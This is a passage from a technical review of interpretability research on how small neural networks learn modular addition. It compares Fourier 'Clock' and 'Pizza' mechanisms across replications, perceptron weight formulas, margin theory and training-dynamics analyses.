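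In *Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, Yuxi Liu (2023) reran Gromov's attention-free network. As controls, Liu plotted the same spectra for an untrained network and for one that had memorised a random table. Both showed only noise, so the waves come from learning addition, not from the method of analysis or from training alone.

### The missing circle

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), an earlier paper by another group that included Ziming Liu, had shown the learned numbers lying on a circle. It plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). 575-lab made the same plot for its own networks and saw no circle. The plots looked alike before training, after memorisation and after generalisation.

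The top two principal components show no clean circle because each frequency's circle needs two dimensions, so four circles of similar size fill eight. Those two components hold only 29–30% of the variance, mixed from several circles. When 575-lab projected the embedding onto a separate plane for each frequency, each plane showed a clean circle. At modulus 113, between 97.6% and 99.6% of the variation within each plane was at the intended frequency. The baseline is about 50%, because choosing the plane to suit a frequency guarantees some fit. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) also describes PCA as a loose approximation of the Fourier circles. The missing circle is therefore not evidence against the first claim.

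feifan, by contrast, reports a clear circle in the top two components, with neighbouring numbers such as 5 and 6 side by side. This is hard to reconcile with the frequencies that feifan removes in a later test, which are 12, 14 and 19. At those frequencies 5 and 6 are between 38 and 61 degrees apart. The two descriptions may come from different networks, but a circle in numerical order needs a dominant frequency of 1.

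575-lab also tracked the circles during training. The circle at frequency 34 was clean by epoch 4,100, less than halfway to generalisation, and the other three became clean between epochs 8,400 and 10,300. The embedding did not change noticeably after epoch 15,000.

An earlier 575-lab run with the same settings, seed and data split ended with five frequencies instead of four, so the seed does not determine which frequencies survive. Its test accuracy was 99.84% instead of 100%. 575-lab attributes these differences to rounding on the graphics processor. The extra frequency was 6, which in the later run had grown to 2.8% of the variance by epoch 9,000 and then faded to 0.1%.

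### Evidence about how the inputs combine

feifan ran the most causal tests on new networks. Removing frequencies 12, 14 and 19 cut accuracy from 99% to about 1%, while removing three random frequencies cost one or two percentage points. The comparison is uneven, because the target frequencies held about 80% of the energy and no set of other frequencies could match that. It still shows that the network needs the waves it has learned.

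feifan also copied internal activations from one sum into the computation of another, and concluded that the neurons use the trigonometric identities for the sum. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Copying activations just before the output can transfer an answer whatever algorithm produced it. The Pizza uses the same circles, so it would also fail if someone removed their frequencies. Periodic embeddings, single-frequency neurons and frequency ablations therefore do not single out the Clock.

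Seven of feifan's 29 networks had not generalised when training stopped at 10,000 epochs. The limit was probably too short, though feifan attributes the failures to chance. The original network only began to generalise around epoch 10,000, and the one in *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* did so between epochs 13,300 and 16,600. The delay shrank quickly with more training data. For one pair of seeds, the network generalised at epoch 9,000 when trained on 30% of the input pairs, at 2,500 with 40% and at 300 with 70%.

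Lin's study is even less informative about which algorithm the network uses, because Lin treats the published algorithm as the known answer and does not compare the Clock with an alternative. The study tests a method that finds features by measuring how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, and checks whether the method recovers the published algorithm's waves. In three sets of weights, the overlap was 3.86 to 3.90 out of a possible 4, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. This is good evidence that the waves are there.

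Only one of these reruns, by Fuentes and colleagues, targeted the combination step. They found the same reduced distortion in new networks that they had measured in the original, though the number of networks that count as replications depends on the criterion. This supports their earlier finding that training moves the network towards exact multiplication without reaching it. Zhong and colleagues went further by retraining the transformer with altered attention.

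### Google's explainer

Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a perceptron with 24 ReLU neurons on addition mod 67 for *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, an interactive article published in August 2023 by Google's PAIR research group. The perceptron has no attention, so this work extends the 2023 result and is not a rerun. The article also shows over a thousand trained networks, but those learned a different task, telling whether the first three digits of a binary sequence contain an odd number of ones.

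Pearce and colleagues began with a simpler network that they could fully explain. They fixed the inputs on one circle and trained only the remaining 20 weights, which connect to five neurons. The trained network reached perfect accuracy, with the five neurons evenly spaced around the circle and their output weights going around a second circle twice as fast.

The doubling has a simple purpose. Write θ and φ for the angles of a and b, and α for the direction of one neuron. Its pre-activation is

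cos(θ − α) + cos(φ − α) = 2 cos((θ − φ)/2) cos((θ + φ)/2 − α).

The neurons therefore respond to half the angle of the sum. That creates an ambiguity, since 1 + 0 and 2 + 66 have the same answer mod 67 but their half-angles point in opposite directions. Doubling the angle at the output brings the two together. If the neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, the logit for a candidate c at angle ψ is exactly proportional to

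cos²((θ − φ)/2) cos(θ + φ − ψ).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first, which the Clock lacks, depends on a − b and makes the network less confident when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

The formula also shows why the largest improvement in Balcells's table does not establish that a network uses the Clock. The squared cosine equals ½ + ½ cos(θ − φ). Keeping only the cosines and sines of the sum in the logits removes the cos(θ − φ) term and leaves ½ cos(θ + φ − ψ). A network of this kind would then look just like a Clock and would probably have a lower loss, because the pairs with the weakest scores would gain the most.

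Pearce and colleagues then returned to the 24-neuron network, which had learned its own embedding. A Fourier transform of its weights showed frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. When they plotted the neurons for each frequency, they saw the same star shapes as in the five-neuron network and concluded that the algorithm was the same. Other training runs gave variations on it. The evidence is mostly visual, and they report no explained variance or ablations for this network. *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, a companion post, lists the lopsided stars at frequencies with more than five neurons as unexplained.

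This work is more independent than the course notebook because it uses a different network and derives its own account of the computation. It is not fully independent, because Pearce and colleagues took the Fourier analysis from Nanda and thank him for his help. They also found that one small network, trained without weight decay, began to generalise and then went back to memorising while its embeddings were periodic, so a periodic embedding alone does not show that a network has learned to add.

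### A multi-seed study of a 12,000-parameter network

Most of the studies above examined one or a few networks in detail. In July 2026, Ootani's *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* measured how often a small network generalises, using at least ten seeds for most comparisons and up to 300 for some. The network has 11,856 parameters, about a twentieth as many as the 2023 transformer. It also differs in having two layers, a width of 16, layer normalisation and some earlier training on English text. Ootani trained it further on sums written as text, with moduli up to 10 so that every answer is a single digit.

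Ootani counts a network as having grokked if its best accuracy on unseen pairs reaches 70%. This definition does not require a delay, and in the main addition runs training accuracy was only slightly ahead of test accuracy, so the results are better read as rates of generalisation than of grokking.

For addition mod 10 with 80% of the pairs in training, the share of networks that generalised depended strongly on weight decay. It was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1, the value that Nanda and colleagues used. Ootani reports ten seeds for each setting, but ten seeds cannot give a rate of 27%, so that figure probably comes from a larger batch in which 81 of 300 networks generalised.

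Part of the rounding result mentioned earlier comes from the same batch. Changing the number of processor threads from one to four alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers. After this change, one seed fell from 80% accuracy to zero, another rose from 25% to 100%, and the total number of successes rose from 74 to 81. The other part of the result comes from moving 100 seeds from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor, which changed the total from 86 to 85.

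Three apparent effects disappeared under closer testing:

- **Thread count.** Using a different number of threads had seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%.
- **Graphics processor.** Training on one had seemed to cut the rate from 95% to 45%.
- **A task that looked too hard.** No network out of ten learned ab + cd mod 10 from about 8% of the possible inputs. With 40% of the inputs, all five that Ootani trained did.

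Ootani describes all three as single-run claims that multi-seed tests overturned. That fits the first two only loosely, because a rate of 55% already requires several seeds. It does not fit the third, where ten seeds gave the same result and changing the settings changed it. The practical advice to compare conditions on the same seeds, and to use many of them, still holds.

Ootani looked for the Fourier mechanism in networks trained on modular addition, 42 at modulus 7 and 42 at modulus 10. For each network, Ootani took the logit of the correct answer across the whole addition table and measured how concentrated its Fourier spectrum was on one frequency. Networks with more concentrated spectra tended to be more accurate on unseen pairs, with a correlation of 0.37 at modulus 7 and 0.65 at modulus 10. Both correlations depend on a few networks, because only three failed to generalise at modulus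 7 and only five succeeded at modulus 10. Ootani also points out that the correlation is partly a consequence of the task, because the correct answers are themselves periodic.

The embeddings did not form the expected circle, and their Fourier concentration was almost unrelated to accuracy. This is weak evidence against the first claim as Nanda and colleagues made it. Ten numbers have only five distinct frequencies, compared with 56 at modulus 113, so a sparse pattern is much harder to distinguish. The network also had only 16 dimensions and used the same vectors to read and produce digits. Ootani states that the study shows a correlation between periodicity and generalisation, not the full causal circuit, and that its measure was not designed to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

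## Networks without attention: a formula for the weights and its tests

Perceptrons have no attention, so studying them can show whether the Fourier mechanism depends on it. Gromov posted a study of a perceptron in January 2023, within days of the paper by Nanda and colleagues. The study gives an explicit formula for weights that solve the task, then checks whether training produces them. The two studies are not fully independent, because Gromov cites the 2022 write-up by Nanda and Lieberum.

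Gromov's main network is the squaring perceptron described earlier, without biases. The loss is the mean squared error, so training pushes the output for the right answer towards 1 and all other outputs towards 0. The network groks under plain gradient descent, even without weight decay.

### Cosine weights and a squared sum

In Gromov's formula each neuron has one frequency k and three phases, α, β and γ, which shift its cosines along the number circle. As before, θ, φ and ψ are the angles of a, b and a candidate answer c at that frequency. The neuron's weights are

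- cos(θ + α) for the first input,
- cos(φ + β) for the second input,
- cos(ψ + γ) for the output c.

With A = θ + α and B = φ + β, the pre-activation is cos A + cos B, and squaring it gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The last two terms come from the cross term, 2 cos A cos B. Squaring therefore multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b, as the Clock requires, which produces a wave in the sum. It also produces a wave in the difference and a wave in each input at twice the frequency, none of which help with addition.

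The output weight then multiplies all of this by cos(ψ + γ). A product of two cosines is half the cosine of the sum of their angles plus half the cosine of the difference, so each neuron adds nine waves to the logit for c:

| Angle of the wave, without phases | Size | Phase left when γ = α + β |
|---|---|---|
| θ + φ − ψ | ½ | 0 |
| θ + φ + ψ | ½ | 2α + 2β |
| θ − φ − ψ | ½ | −2β |
| θ − φ + ψ | ½ | 2α |
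| 2θ − ψ | ¼ | α − β |
| 2θ + ψ | ¼ | 3α + β |
| 2φ − ψ | ¼ | β − α |
| 2φ + ψ | ¼ | α + 3β |
| ψ | 1 | α + β |

The phase condition γ = α + β removes the phase from the first wave, which then peaks at the right answer in every neuron, so these contributions add up. The other eight waves keep their phases and mostly cancel if α and β vary randomly and independently from neuron to neuron. Over N neurons, the first wave reaches a height of ½N, while the others typically grow only as the square root of N. A network with 100 times as many neurons therefore has about ten times the signal-to-noise ratio.

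For P = 97 there are 48 frequencies. If the neurons cover them all equally, the first wave adds up to the exact formula given earlier for the addition table, apart from its scale and a constant. The squared-error loss favours this equal coverage because Fourier expansions are unique, so no smaller set of frequencies can give 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others.

### The formula against trained weights

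Gromov trained networks with gradient descent and with AdamW, and found approximately periodic weights in both cases. The values of α + β − γ clustered strongly around zero, more tightly with AdamW. In the trained network, the Fourier spectrum of the output for the answer 6 mod 97 had one series of peaks, corresponding to a + b = 6. The formula with random phases gave the same peaks plus faint ones for 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6, three of the unwanted waves in the table above.

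Training therefore cancels the unwanted waves better than random phases do, and the trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula. Gromov attributes this to the fact that an optimiser can tune the phases together. However, the trained weights are worse than the formula in one respect, because some of their Fourier energy stays outside each neuron's main frequency. More data and longer training reduce this stray energy.

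Gromov uses plots to make the comparison, and does not report an FVE or a test that replaces the trained weights with the formula. But the second claim is easier to establish here than in the transformer. Squaring is the only non-linear step, so if the weights are cosines that satisfy the phase condition, the algebra above describes the whole computation.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later extended Gromov's formula to longer sums, and a network that learned to add four numbers mod 11 had qualitatively similar periodic weights. *Assign and Add* (2026) shows only one neuron, from a model trained on compositional arithmetic. Its pre-activations nearly match Gromov's formula at frequency 11, but they do not show how the model uses the neuron.

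### ReLU instead of squaring

Gromov found that the same weights also work with ReLU neurons if the network is wider, but had no proof. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, supply one. They show that a ReLU neuron with Gromov's weights contributes, on average over random phases,

4/(3π²) · cos(θ + φ − ψ)

to the logit for c. This is the Clock's score multiplied by about 0.135. To see where it comes from, write the pre-activation as 2 cos((A + B)/2) cos((A − B)/2). Averaging the ReLU's output over the second angle leaves a multiple of |cos((A + B)/2)|. This absolute value goes through one full cycle each time A + B makes a full turn, so it contains the wave cos(A + B).

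As the network gets wider, its logits approach this average and the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero. But the guarantee is very loose. At P = 113, the bound on the probability of error for a single pair falls below 1 only at about nine billion neurons, because the proof allows every neuron to have the same frequency, which makes neighbouring answers hard to separate. If the neurons covered all 56 frequencies equally, the same argument would need about 21,000 neurons. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 2,000, so their proof does not explain why networks of practical width succeed.

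To test what the ReLU contributes, He and colleagues trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on the full table mod 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and eˣ. With x and x³ it fell to 4.1% and 3.6%, about the 4.3% expected by chance. This is because ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|, and the ½x part cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases, so the network depends on the absolute value. Any replacement works if it has a suitable even part, meaning a part that takes the same value at x and −x.

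Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained networks with different activation functions from the start. Networks with squaring or ReLU generalised well at suitable weight decay, while those with tanh, which has no even part, generalised poorly. These tests are better evidence about the second claim than a Fourier spectrum is, because they change the step that combines the inputs. But the swap test cannot distinguish squaring from taking an absolute value, since the network works with either.

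### Why the largest margin needs every frequency

A network can also fit the whole addition table with weights that have no sparse Fourier structure. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct an example in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* and argue that training doesn't produce such solutions because Fourier solutions have a larger margin.

The margin on one pair is the logit of the right answer minus the highest wrong logit, and the margin of a network is its smallest margin over the table. Doubling every weight in a squaring network multiplies its logits by eight without changing any answer, so a fair comparison must fix the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues measure that size with the L2,3 norm, computed by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector, adding the cubes and taking the cube root of the sum. They cite an earlier theorem that the networks with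 the lowest penalised loss approach the largest possible margin as the penalty on this norm shrinks to zero.

Their own theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, squared activations, no biases and at least 4(P − 1) neurons, trained on all P² pairs. The largest possible margin is then √(2/27) / (√P · (P − 1)), and every network that reaches it has three properties:

- All three sets of weights in a neuron are cosines of the same frequency and equal size.
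- The phases satisfy γ = α + β.
- Every one of the (P − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The first two properties follow from a formula for a neuron's average margin. The margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of three Fourier coefficients, one from each set of weights. If a neuron splits its energy equally between two frequencies, each coefficient shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products add up to only 71% of what one frequency would give. When the neuron uses a single frequency, the phase condition makes that frequency's product as large as possible.

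No frequency has an advantage in this average. All frequencies appear because a network's margin depends on its worst case, and the largest margin requires all wrong answers to have equal logits. A pattern with one value for the right answer and another for all wrong answers contains every frequency.

In the worked sum for the original transformer, with its five key frequencies at equal weight, the right answer beats the best wrong one by 2.41, or 0.48 per frequency. With all 56 frequencies, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −½, a gap of 1.01 per frequency. When the L2,3 norm is fixed, spreading the weights over more frequencies does not reduce the total strength of the output, so using all 56 instead of five roughly doubles the margin. He and colleagues found a similar advantage when they constructed networks mod 23 with 128 neurons of fixed strength. The loss was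 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

The choice of norm probably explains part of the contrast with the transformer, which uses only a handful of frequencies. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. In a squaring network with the same number of neurons per frequency, this makes the total output strength fall as one over the square root of the number of frequencies. The five-frequency network would then have about 1.6 times the margin of the 56-frequency one. The transformer's neurons also all share an embedding, and networks tend to use fewer frequencies when they train an embedding.

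Morwani and colleagues checked their predictions at P = 71. In a squaring network trained with an L2,3 penalty, almost all of each neuron's Fourier power was at one frequency, every frequency appeared in some neuron, and the margin approached the theoretical maximum. In a ReLU network with an ordinary squared penalty, which the theorem does not cover, about 90% of a typical neuron's power was at its main frequency.

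The theorem does not explain generalisation, because it assumes that the network trains on every pair. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, also point out that it describes the best solution but not when the structure forms. They calculate that even in a maximum-margin network, only two-fifths of the variation in the neurons' outputs depends on the sum alone. The rest is waves in a − b, 2a and 2b, which the output weights have to cancel. In their ReLU networks mod 31, the share that depends on the sum alone was about 12% at the end of a training period in which every run reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs.

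### How a neuron settles on one frequency

He et al. studied how training arrives at these weights. In their ReLU network, trained on addition mod 23, each of the 512 neurons ended up with one dominant frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. The network uses the same weights for both inputs, so α = β and the phase condition becomes γ = 2α, which the trained neurons satisfied almost exactly.

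To explain it, He and colleagues analysed squared activations, small starting weights and training on the full table. While the weights are small, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability, and each neuron develops independently of the others. The frequencies within a neuron also develop independently. For one frequency, let r be the size of the input wave, s the size of the output wave and D = 2α − γ the phase misalignment. Early in training these change approximately as

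dr/dt = 2P · r · s · cos D
ds/dt = P · r² · cos D
dD/dt = −P · (4s − r²/s) · sin D.

The first two equations make the waves grow when the misalignment is below 90 degrees. If r and s start equal, the third equation drives the misalignment towards zero. Larger waves grow faster, so one frequency's small initial lead over another becomes a large one. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, with r = √2 · s in each, but one starts 10% larger. By the time the larger one would grow without limit in this approximation, the smaller has reached only 11 times its starting size.

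He and colleagues call this a lottery, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting size and misalignment. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that different seeds lead to different key frequencies. In an online account of their work, He and colleagues also write that the starting values entirely determine the final network. That does not hold for transformers in practice, since 575-lab's two runs from the same seed ended with different numbers of frequencies.

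The theory also simplifies the networks in the experiments. He and colleagues report that training with squared activations is often unstable in practice, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest. ReLU training is more reliable, but its neurons are less pure because some energy leaks from a neuron's main frequency to multiples of it. This leakage may explain why the ReLU neurons of Morwani and colleagues were only about 90% pure. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the input weights leak only to odd multiples. Their proposition puts that restriction on the output weights instead, apparently swapping the two layers.

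Two other theoretical papers also find that networks can learn frequencies one at a time. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes this for a squaring network mod 20 whose input encoding contains three waves of different strengths. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) proves a similar result for neurons that multiply their inputs directly and start with vanishingly small weights. The second paper explicitly excludes generalisation, since its networks also train on the full table.

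Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, that the analysis by He and colleagues assumes the Fourier basis from the start. They derive the basis from the training data instead. For a fixed a, the addition table shifts every b by the same amount, to b + a. All such shifts have the same eigenvectors (the patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant), which are the Fourier waves. Early training therefore treats each frequency separately. The same reasoning predicts a different set of patterns for XOR, an operation on binary digits, and trained networks developed those patterns.

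Wang and colleagues checked the prediction for individual neurons by comparing full training with their simplified equations in a 50-neuron network for addition mod 7. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93% of those ended with the frequency the simplified equations predicted. With only three possible frequencies, chance agreement would be about a third. The network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The derivation needs an activation function that is smooth near zero, so it does not apply directly to ReLU, although ReLU networks behaved similarly in the experiments.

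### A neuron that does not settle

Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a neuron that is active at the start need not end up with one frequency. The proof applies to a network with a single ReLU neuron, trained on the full table without weight decay, for any prime P ≥ 5.

In the basic construction the neuron is active only on the pair (0, 0), and its output weights favour the wrong answers. Training lowers the loss by making the neuron less active, and its output reaches zero before training corrects the output weights. The neuron then outputs zero on every pair and receives no further updates. Each set of its weights has one value at the number 0 and another value everywhere else, so the set's energy is spread equally over all frequencies, with 1.8% at each when P = 113.

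An appendix that GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited describes a second kind of failure, in which the neuron stays active but memorises a single cell of the table. It also extends the counterexample to gradient descent with fixed steps and to smooth functions that are exactly zero for negative inputs. The results do not cover Adam, random batches of training data, or functions such as softplus that are positive everywhere.

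Memana proves that such failures have a positive probability under random starting weights, but that probability can be tiny. A typical random neuron is active on about half of the table, so at P = 113 a neuron almost never starts with exactly one active pair. A single neuron also cannot learn modular addition, and the theorem of Morwani and colleagues requires at least 448 neurons at this modulus. Wide networks can tolerate some failures. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero, and the few that grew were mostly concentrated on one frequency. The counterexample therefore rules out a guarantee for every neuron, but it is not evidence against Fourier representations in networks that learn to add.

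### Separate and shared input weights

A perceptron's logits depend on whether its two inputs share weights. Gromov's network has separate weights for a and b, so α − β varies between neurons and the waves 2θ − ψ and 2φ − ψ cancel. In the shared-weight network of He and colleagues, α − β is zero, so those two waves remain no matter how many neurons the network has, and they peak at the wrong answers 2a and 2b.

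For 17 + 9 mod 23, the right answer is 3 and the false peaks are at 11 and 18. He et al. prove that each false peak is half as high as the true one if the network has squared activations, uses all frequencies equally and spreads its phases evenly. The network can still answer correctly with high confidence if its weights are large enough.

At a single frequency, the three surviving waves add up to

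½ cos(θ + φ − ψ) + ¼ cos(2θ − ψ) + ¼ cos(2φ − ψ) = cos²((θ − φ)/2) · cos(θ + φ − ψ).

Pearce and colleagues derived this formula for their five-neuron network, including the factor that depends on a − b. With separate weights and independent phases, only the first wave remains, and the logits match the Clock's score. Wang and colleagues' average for ReLU neurons has the same form. Perceptrons therefore reproduce the Fourier representation, and their neurons can multiply the two inputs' waves without attention. Whether their logits also match the Clock's score depends on how the waves cancel.

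## Clock and Pizza: the same task solved in two ways

A transformer can combine its inputs in two places, the attention heads and the ReLU neurons. Perceptrons add with neurons alone, so a transformer might do the same. Zhong and colleagues tested this by training transformers with ordinary attention, with constant attention and with blends of the two. The networks they examined most closely all place numbers on circles, as the first claim requires. But they concluded that only some of those networks multiply the inputs as the second claim describes.

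### Two networks at modulus 59

The architecture is nearly the same as that of Nanda and colleagues. The training recipe differs more:

| Setting | Nanda and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 113 | 59 |
| Pairs used for training | 30% | 80% |
| Input tokens | a, b, equals sign | a, b |
| Weight decay | 1 | 2 |
| Epochs | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Zhong and colleagues chose a small modulus and a large training set to speed up training, and discarded the minority of runs that did not reach 100% accuracy on unseen pairs. With so much training data, these networks probably generalised without a delay, as Nanda and colleagues' networks did, so the disagreement is only about the algorithm.

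Zhong and colleagues use two networks as their main examples. Model B has ordinary attention, and they identify it as a Clock. In Model A, which they identify as a Pizza, every attention weight is always 1, so it is in effect a ReLU perceptron. One sentence at the start of their fourth section mistakenly swaps the labels, but the rest of the paper contradicts it.

### From the midpoint to the answer

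The Clock multiplies coordinates to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, while the Pizza gets nearly the same result by averaging. For one circle, let θ, φ and ψ again be the angles of a, b and a candidate answer c.

1. **Average the two points.** The sum-to-product identities give the coordinates of the midpoint:
   x = ½(cos θ + cos φ) = cos((θ − φ)/2) · cos((θ + φ)/2)
   y = ½(sin θ + sin φ) = cos((θ − φ)/2) · sin((θ + φ)/2)
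2. **Take absolute values and subtract.** With t = (θ + φ)/2,
   |x| − |y| = |cos((θ − φ)/2)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|).
3. **Double the angle.** Since |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, and 2t = θ + φ, the result is approximately
   |cos((θ − φ)/2)| · cos(θ + φ).
   Repeating steps 2 and 3 with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the same expression with sin(θ + φ).
4. **Score.** Multiplying these two quantities by cos ψ and sin ψ and adding them gives the logit for c:
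   |cos((θ − φ)/2)| · cos(θ + φ − ψ).

For frequency k, the Pizza's logit for a candidate answer c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/59. The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first depends on the difference between the inputs, which is irrelevant to the answer.

In step 1, all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, because cos((θ − φ)/2) can be negative, and the absolute values in step 2 make the two sides equivalent. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name "Pizza". ReLU neurons can supply the absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

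The approximation in step 3 works because cos 2t is exactly (|cos t| − |sin t|) · (|cos t| + |sin t|), and the second factor only varies between 1 and 1.41. The approximation therefore always has the right sign and is never off by more than 0.17. This simplest version is still slightly too coarse for 59 numbers. It misplaces the final angle by up to 3.2 degrees, which is more than half the 6.1 degrees between neighbouring answers, so on a single circle a few sums would come out as the neighbouring answer.

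Trained networks use more neurons and get a cleaner wave. Zhong and colleagues traced the weights of a perceptron with two hidden layers that adds the vectors for a and b before its first layer. For one circle, 44 first-layer neurons carry the signal. When the input is a point at angle t on the unit circle, the weighted sum of their outputs closely follows 8 cos(2t + 2), which has the doubled angle that step 3 requires. The second layer's ReLU does almost nothing, since removing it left accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷. This analysis is the most direct evidence for the Pizza mechanism because it comes from the weights rather than the pattern of the outputs. Yip and colleagues later explained how such sums work by treating them as numerical integration.

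The five-neuron network of Pearce and colleagues has almost the same score, but with the first factor squared. The difference comes from the activation function. Halving the input to a ReLU halves its output, while halving the input to a squaring neuron divides its output by four.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that any weighted sum of cos θ, sin θ, cos φ and sin φ that weights the two inputs equally is cos((θ − φ)/2) times some function of θ + φ, which makes the factor hard to avoid. They therefore define the Pizza by the factor |cos((θ − φ)/2)| in the logits, not by a particular arrangement of neurons. This definition makes it easy to sort many networks automatically, but "Pizza" then describes a network's outputs more than how it computes them.

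### Numbers on opposite sides of the circle

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, which are 8, 10 and 0. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 26 are 29 steps apart on a circle of 59 steps, so the factor |cos((θ − φ)/2)| is only 0.03.

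The other two circles compensate, because inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The table lists the factor for equal inputs and for the difference that is worst for each circle.

| a − b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
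| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |

A difference of 26 is also the worst overall when the three circles have equal weight. The right answer scores only 0.07 higher than the next-best answer, which is 20 places away, compared with a gap of 1.06 when a = b. Because even the smallest gap is positive, the formula always picks the right answer, but a small error elsewhere in the network can make a wrong answer score higher when the gap is only 0.07.

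Zhong and colleagues tested this with a method called circle isolation. They replaced the embedding table with its projection onto two principal components at a time, which in these networks leaves a single circle, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With the first six components, which contain three circles, Model B got every pair right and Model A got 91.4%. A footnote gives 99.7% for the same three circles in Model A, and the paper does not explain the difference.

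After isolation, Model B's logits for the correct answers varied with a + b, although the Clock's formula gives every correct answer the same logit. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network computes the angle of the sum almost perfectly and that the errors come from the last step, where it compares that angle with those of the candidate answers. Pairs with the same sum would then share the same error.

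Model A also has three weaker circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. Doubling the frequency turns opposite points into coincident ones, so these accompanying circles are strongest exactly where the main circles are weakest. The midpoint on the doubled circle is cos(θ − φ) times the point at angle θ + φ, and the network subtracts it, which adds

−cos(θ − φ) · cos(θ + φ − ψ)

to the logit. This part needs no non-linear operation. If it has 0.42 times the strength of the main circle, the factor in front of cos(θ + φ − ψ) no longer runs from 0 to 1 but stays between about 0.42 and 0.72. Accompanying circles can therefore make a Pizza's output more like a Clock's.

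The three accompanying circles contribute little in the finished Model A. When only one of them is present, the formula explains about 97% of the variance in the logits, but the model gets just 16.7% of pairs right using all three alone, and removing them leaves accuracy at 99.7%. They seem to matter more earlier in training. In a constant-attention network after 600 epochs, removing an accompanying circle cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form to cover the weak pairs and that weight decay later shrinks them.

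### The fit to the logits

Circle isolation also allowed a direct comparison of the two formulas on all 205,379 logits of Model A (59 candidate answers for each of 3,481 input pairs).

| Isolated circle | FVE of the Pizza formula | FVE of the Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% |
| Frequency 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% |
| Frequency 44 | 99.28% | 75.38% |

The Clock's 75% does not mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock, because the Clock and Pizza formulas overlap. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) constructed logits that followed the Pizza formula exactly and found that the Clock formula explained 81% of their variance, more than it explains for Model A. The reverse fit also gave 81%. This figure follows from the formulas, since the factor |cos((θ − φ)/2)| averages 2/π over all pairs and its square averages ½, making the shared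 part of the variance (2/π)² ÷ ½ = 8/π², or 0.81.

If the original network, trained at modulus 113, were a pure Pizza, the fit of a single cosine or sine of the sum would be at most about 81% in each output direction. Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 98% in these directions, and 95% for the logits. Their network is therefore not a pure Pizza, but these fits do not rule out a mixture or another way of producing the Clock's output.

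### Two measures for sorting networks

To classify large numbers of networks, Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the formulas into two measures.

**Gradient symmetricity** measures how similarly the network responds to small changes in its two inputs. For a pair (a, b) and a candidate c, it compares two gradients of the logit for c, one with respect to the embedding vector of a and the other with respect to that of b. Each gradient points in the direction in which moving that vector raises the logit fastest. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Gradient symmetricity is the average of this similarity over a set of triples (a, b, c). Zhong and colleagues used 100 random triples.

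A network that uses only the sum of the two vectors has identical gradients with respect to each, so an ideal Pizza has a gradient similarity of 100%. For an ideal Clock, differentiating the product formula gives one gradient at angle ψ − φ and the other at angle ψ − θ. Their similarity is cos(θ − φ), which averages zero over all pairs.

**Distance irrelevance** measures how little the correct logits depend on a − b. Group the correct logits by the value of a − b, compute the standard deviation within each group, average these over all groups and divide by the standard deviation of all correct logits together:

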